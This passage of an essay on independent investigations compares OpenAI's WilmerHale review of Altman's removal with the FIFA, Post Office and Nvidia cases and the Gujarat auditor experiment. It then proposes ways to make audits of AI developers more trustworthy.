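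In three months, the firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. But OpenAI did not disclose how many documents it had collected, how the firm searched them or whether anyone copied personal phones, so an outsider cannot estimate what the search missed.

OpenAI announced the outcome on 8 March 2024. The published findings run to a little over 200 words:

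- A breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to his removal.
- The board's public statement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales".
- The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners.
- The directors expected their decision to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.
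- They acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, without a full inquiry, and without giving Altman a chance to respond.
- They had the discretion to dismiss him, but his conduct did not require it.

The summary's second finding comes closest to addressing Altman's candour. In their statement of 17 November, the directors accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board. WilmerHale therefore confirmed that they had given their real reason, but OpenAI published no finding on whether that reason was justified. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) noted that the company had not explained what caused the loss of trust or how it led to his dismissal.

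The list of topics that did not cause the removal has the same gap. It covers what OpenAI told investors, customers and business partners, but not what Altman told his directors, which was the old board's complaint. The words about product safety describe only the directors' motives, though readers could easily take them as a finding that Altman had been truthful about safety. Directors who thought GPT-4 was safe could still have removed a chief executive for falsely telling them that a committee had approved changes.

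The summary does not mention GPT-4's approvals, the Startup Fund, the attempt to remove Helen Toner or the dispute with Murati over GPT-4 Turbo. WilmerHale may have examined all four and found innocent explanations, or it may have found that Altman had misled people but that the board could reasonably keep him. The published findings are consistent with either outcome. The summary's criticism of the old board's process is more specific, and Sutskever's later testimony that the process was rushed supports it.

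WilmerHale may never have written a full report. OpenAI said that the firm "briefed" the special committee several times and that the committee was "reviewing the WilmerHale findings", but never mentioned a written report. PYMNTS, a business news site, wrote in 2026 that OpenAI had not made "the report" public, but it may have meant the findings more loosely. The public does have OpenAI's own summary. If WilmerHale delivered its conclusions only orally, later directors would have to rely on the memories and notes of those who heard them.

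### The dispute over telling jurors about the review

Before Musk's lawsuit went to trial, his lawyers asked the court to keep WilmerHale's investigation and findings from the jurors. They argued that the material was hearsay, that it would unfairly prejudice the jurors, and that OpenAI was disclosing privileged work selectively. PYMNTS reported that they expected OpenAI to present a one-sided summary.

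Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California mostly agreed in *Pretrial Order No. 2*, dated 25 March 2026. She allowed OpenAI's witnesses to testify that the company had consulted lawyers about Altman's removal, but not that "a prominent law firm conducted an independent investigation" on which OpenAI relied. She also saw no basis for admitting the press release announcing the results or the related board resolutions.

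She said that if OpenAI described the scope or nature of the investigation to support its case, the court would need a "mini-trial on the investigation itself". Musk's lawyers would have been entitled to ask whom WilmerHale had interviewed, what it had read and what it had left out. She applied similar reasoning to the decisions of the California and Delaware attorneys general not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, because nobody from either office was going to testify and face cross-examination.

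The order shows how little weight a court may give to a conclusion whose basis the other side cannot examine. It is not a finding that WilmerHale was biased or wrong. Instead of the summary, jurors heard sworn testimony from several people involved in the removal. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, they decided the case on the filing deadline, in an advisory verdict that the judge adopted. The missing review therefore probably did not change the result.

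### FIFA and the summary its investigator disowned

If WilmerHale's lawyers had thought OpenAI's summary was misleading, their duty of confidentiality to the client would generally have kept them from saying so publicly. Michael Garcia, a former US prosecutor, had more freedom to speak publicly when he led the investigative half of the ethics committee at FIFA, football's world governing body. He spent about two years investigating how Russia and Qatar won the right to host the 2018 and 2022 World Cups.

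Garcia delivered a report of about 430 pages in September 2014, but FIFA did not publish it. That November, Hans-Joachim Eckert, a German judge who led the committee's other half, released a 42-page summary in which he concluded that any misconduct had been too limited to justify reopening the votes. Within hours, Garcia said the summary contained "numerous materially incomplete and erroneous representations" of his findings. FIFA's appeal committee ruled that Garcia could not appeal because the summary was not a formal decision, and he resigned in December.

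Two women who had given Garcia evidence also complained. Eckert had not named them, but he described them closely enough for journalists to identify them, and he questioned their credibility. Witnesses who had spoken to Garcia in confidence had no say in how Eckert would use their interviews.

FIFA published the full report in June 2017, after a German newspaper obtained it. The report contained no proof that Russia or Qatar had bought the votes, and Qatar said that the full text vindicated it. But it contained far more about improper favours and lobbying than Eckert's summary did. The summary's main conclusion was therefore defensible on Garcia's evidence, but Garcia had good reason to object to how Eckert described that evidence.

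Garcia could not compel anyone outside football to testify. The Russian bid committee told his team that it had leased its computers and that their owner had since destroyed them. In 2020 US prosecutors, who could compel testimony and evidence, alleged that several FIFA officials had taken bribes to vote for Russia or Qatar. Both countries deny buying votes.

### The Post Office and Second Sight

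The UK Post Office restricted its investigators much earlier in the process. Between 1999 and 2015, it prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches for theft or false accounting, relying on shortfalls recorded by its accounting system, Horizon. Many of them insisted that the software was wrong. In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, to look into their cases.

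Second Sight wrote in its interim report of July 2013 that it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with Horizon, and the Post Office quoted this finding for years. The firm also disclosed in the report that software defects had affected 76 branches. The words "so far" mattered because the investigators had examined only a handful of cases.

A week later, one of the Post Office's outside lawyers, Simon Clarke, advised it that an important expert witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. Until 2020, the Post Office kept this advice from the people convicted in its prosecutions. Second Sight had never seen the advice either, so it could not use it to correct its interim conclusion.

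As Second Sight became more critical, it had more trouble getting evidence. Its investigators told a parliamentary committee in February 2015 that the Post Office was refusing to hand over complete prosecution files. The following month, the Post Office ended the firm's contract and closed the working group that supervised its cases. The firm's final report in April criticised both Horizon and the way the Post Office had investigated losses. The Post Office rejected the criticisms.

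Branch operators then sued, and under the court's disclosure rules they obtained records that Second Sight had lacked, including a log of known errors kept by Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs could cause shortfalls in branch accounts, and that the original version of Horizon was not "remotely robust". Appeal judges quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive when it dismissed Second Sight, apologised at a public inquiry, where she testified that she had been too trusting and did not believe there had been a conspiracy.

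Second Sight's experience shows that an interim finding of no evidence is informative only if the investigators had the records in which evidence would appear. An outsider who read the 2013 report could have asked how many cases it covered and whether the firm had seen the error log. If a company ends a review just as it becomes critical, that is also a reason to demand the investigators' working papers.

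### Nvidia and Jensen Huang

The board of Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, announced conclusions before its investigators had reached any. On 8 November 2026, after reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Jensen Huang, the co-founder and chief executive, the board announced an inquiry by a committee of independent directors. YAC News' *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that in the same statement the board expressed confidence in Huang and said it had "no reason to believe" that national security or company secrets had been harmed.

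Two days later the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz to conduct what Nvidia called a "thorough and independent investigation". Huang resigned that week. The new chair, Harvey Jones, told investors on 17 November that the board did not intend to bring him back, but on 23 November the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. President Trump took credit for the decision.

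The board's reasons for reinstating Huang are more troubling than the reinstatement. A company can reasonably let an executive work while it investigates, especially if he denies wrongdoing and losing him would do great damage. But Nvidia announced that the directors were satisfied with his candour after "a series of discussions and meetings with Mr. Huang". They also relied on government officials to conclude that he posed no security risk. If Kim's team finds that Huang was not candid, the committee will have to contradict the whole board, including its own members.

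By mid-November, Nvidia had not disclosed who had set the scope of Kim's work, which directors were overseeing him, or whether the company would publish his findings. Jones has been a director since 1993 and held about seven million Nvidia shares in June, according to YAC News, but the company had not said whether he was on the committee. Under the reasoning in the Oracle case, a judge would want to know about Jones's 33 years of working with Huang, even if no one doubted Jones's integrity. A large shareholding can weaken a director's independence, but it can also give the director a reason to want problems fixed.

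On the day it reinstated Huang, Nvidia said that a new chief compliance officer would report to a board committee. A week later, it changed the plan so that the officer would report to Huang as well as to the board, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026). Adrian Balfour, who runs an advisory firm, said that dual reporting was normal and that the critical question was which side could hire and fire the officer and set the officer's pay.

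As of 4 December 2026, Huang was still chief executive and the committee's investigation remained open. The Straits Times' *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test* (2026) reports that senators had questioned him the day before about chips allegedly diverted to China, his personal relationships and the board's decision to take him back, and that some had talked of subpoenaing directors. Huang has said there is no evidence that chips were diverted. He testified that he had spoken to Trump twice between his resignation and his return, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered the board access to the administration.

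Bill Birmingham, an investment researcher, told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the directors were very unlikely to act against Huang before receiving the findings. The public may not have to rely on those findings alone, because the SEC has opened a civil inquiry into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, Nolan reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. The agency can demand emails without the board's permission.

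### Changing who hires and pays the auditor

The best experimental evidence on reforming paid reviews comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law there required many plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

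About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate high enough to cover the cost of an honest audit.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements, and auditors knew that this could happen.
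4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid pollution), while the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

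The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Repeated measurements alone could be a powerful deterrent. If engineers recheck a random 20% of readings and detect every false one they recheck, an auditor who files ten false readings has an 89% chance of being caught.

Much of this could work for technical audits of AI developers. Companies could pay into a fund run by a regulator, and the regulator would assign the auditors. A second team could repeat a sample of the auditor's tests on the same saved version of a model, much as Gujarat's engineers returned to the same chimneys. Random assignment would be harder, because there are few frontier developers and few qualified auditors without ties to them. Still, choosing at random among even three acceptable firms would stop a company from replacing an auditor who had criticised it.

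The White House accord leaves out these protections. Each developer is to hire its own auditor by 31 December, which is essentially the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. AI companies and their auditors may care more about their reputations than the companies and auditors in Gujarat did, but the accord has no announced programme of repeat tests to show whether they do.

The experiment applies less well to an investigation of what an executive knew. A second law firm could reread a sample of the documents and repeat a few interviews, but it could not remeasure a chief executive's state of mind, and it would be harder to get a fresh account from witnesses who had already told their story. The change in who appoints the investigators is easier to copy. When the US Justice Department requires an outside monitor as part of a settlement, the company typically proposes several candidates and the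 department chooses. A regulator could ask to choose the investigators in the same way before agreeing to rely on a company's own review.

### Internal auditors

Jonas Schuett has recommended that AI developers have a standing internal audit function. One advantage is that when someone makes an accusation, the audit staff already have access to the company's systems and know what normal records look like.

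In 2002, such a team uncovered fraud at WorldCom, a US telecommunications company. Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, began looking into unusual accounting for capital spending. The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the work, but her team continued, often at night, and found $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses that the company had recorded as investments. Cooper took the findings to the head of the board's audit committee. The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed the false entries. Sullivan later pleaded guilty to fraud.

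Cooper's position was weaker than it should have been, since she reported to Sullivan for most purposes. She succeeded partly because she could also go to the audit committee and was willing to take the risk. A board that wants to depend less on an auditor's courage should itself control the head of audit's pay and dismissal. Balfour raised the same point about Nvidia's compliance officer.

At an AI developer, internal auditors could choose releases at random and compare the evaluation logs with what executives had told the board. With such a team in 2022, OpenAI could have checked within hours of the board meeting how many GPT-4 enhancements the safety committee had approved. The audit team would need engineers who understand the tests, and those engineers might hope to return to a research team run by the people they were auditing. The team's reports would normally stay inside the company,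 but an outside investigator could later demand them to show what the directors had known.

### Agreeing on publication before the findings exist

A company that decides whether to publish a review after seeing its findings can mislead people even if it leaves the report unchanged. Suppose 100 companies investigate their chief executives, and 60 reviews clear the executive while 40 find misconduct. If the companies publish all the favourable reports and a quarter of the others, the public sees 70 reports, of which 86% clear the executive. In this example, every unpublished report found misconduct, but in reality some companies would also withhold favourable reports on legal advice.

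A board can avoid this by announcing terms when it appoints the investigators. The terms would need to cover the questions under investigation, a publication date, and who may redact the report and on what grounds. They should also let the investigators list the evidence they asked for and did not get, and publicly correct the company if it misdescribes their work. Garcia's public objection was the main reason anyone doubted Eckert's summary at the time.

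Lawyers will object that publication could waive privilege and help plaintiffs. The usual answer is for the investigators to write a factual report for release and put their legal advice in a separate document. This only reduces the risk, because plaintiffs can still use the factual report to decide what evidence to seek. Directors who fear a large lawsuit may refuse such terms, and investors or regulators can decide what to infer from the refusal.

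AI developers can legitimately redact some material, such as details of model design or instructions for a cyberattack. METR's agreement with OpenAI let the company remove non-public material from a report on such matters. A report on an allegation that an executive misled the board needs far less secrecy, because the important facts are usually who said what, when, and what they had read. If the company and the investigators disagree about a passage, a retired judge could read it and decide.

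### Giving the accused a chance to reply

Fair publication also requires giving people notice of criticism before it appears. In statutory public inquiries in the UK, the chair must send a person a warning letter and allow a reasonable time to respond before publishing significant criticism of them. Notice protects the accused and also improves the report, because the person who wrote an ambiguous email may be the only one who can point to the message that explains it. OpenAI's old board did not give Altman this notice, and WilmerHale criticised it for that.

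Letting people respond to criticism before publication delays the report. The UK's inquiry into the Iraq war spent most of a year collecting responses from the people it proposed to criticise. A company's review involves fewer people, so two or three weeks should normally be enough. Investigators can show each person only the relevant passages and the documents behind them, and publish any reply alongside the criticism. Executives should be able to correct the report but not veto it.

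Giving an accused chief executive advance notice of a report's criticisms is riskier while they still run the AI developer, because a passage about one meeting could expose a source. Before sending the passage, investigators can remove details that only one witness knew, and the board can bar the executive from decisions about witnesses' pay and jobs until well after publication.
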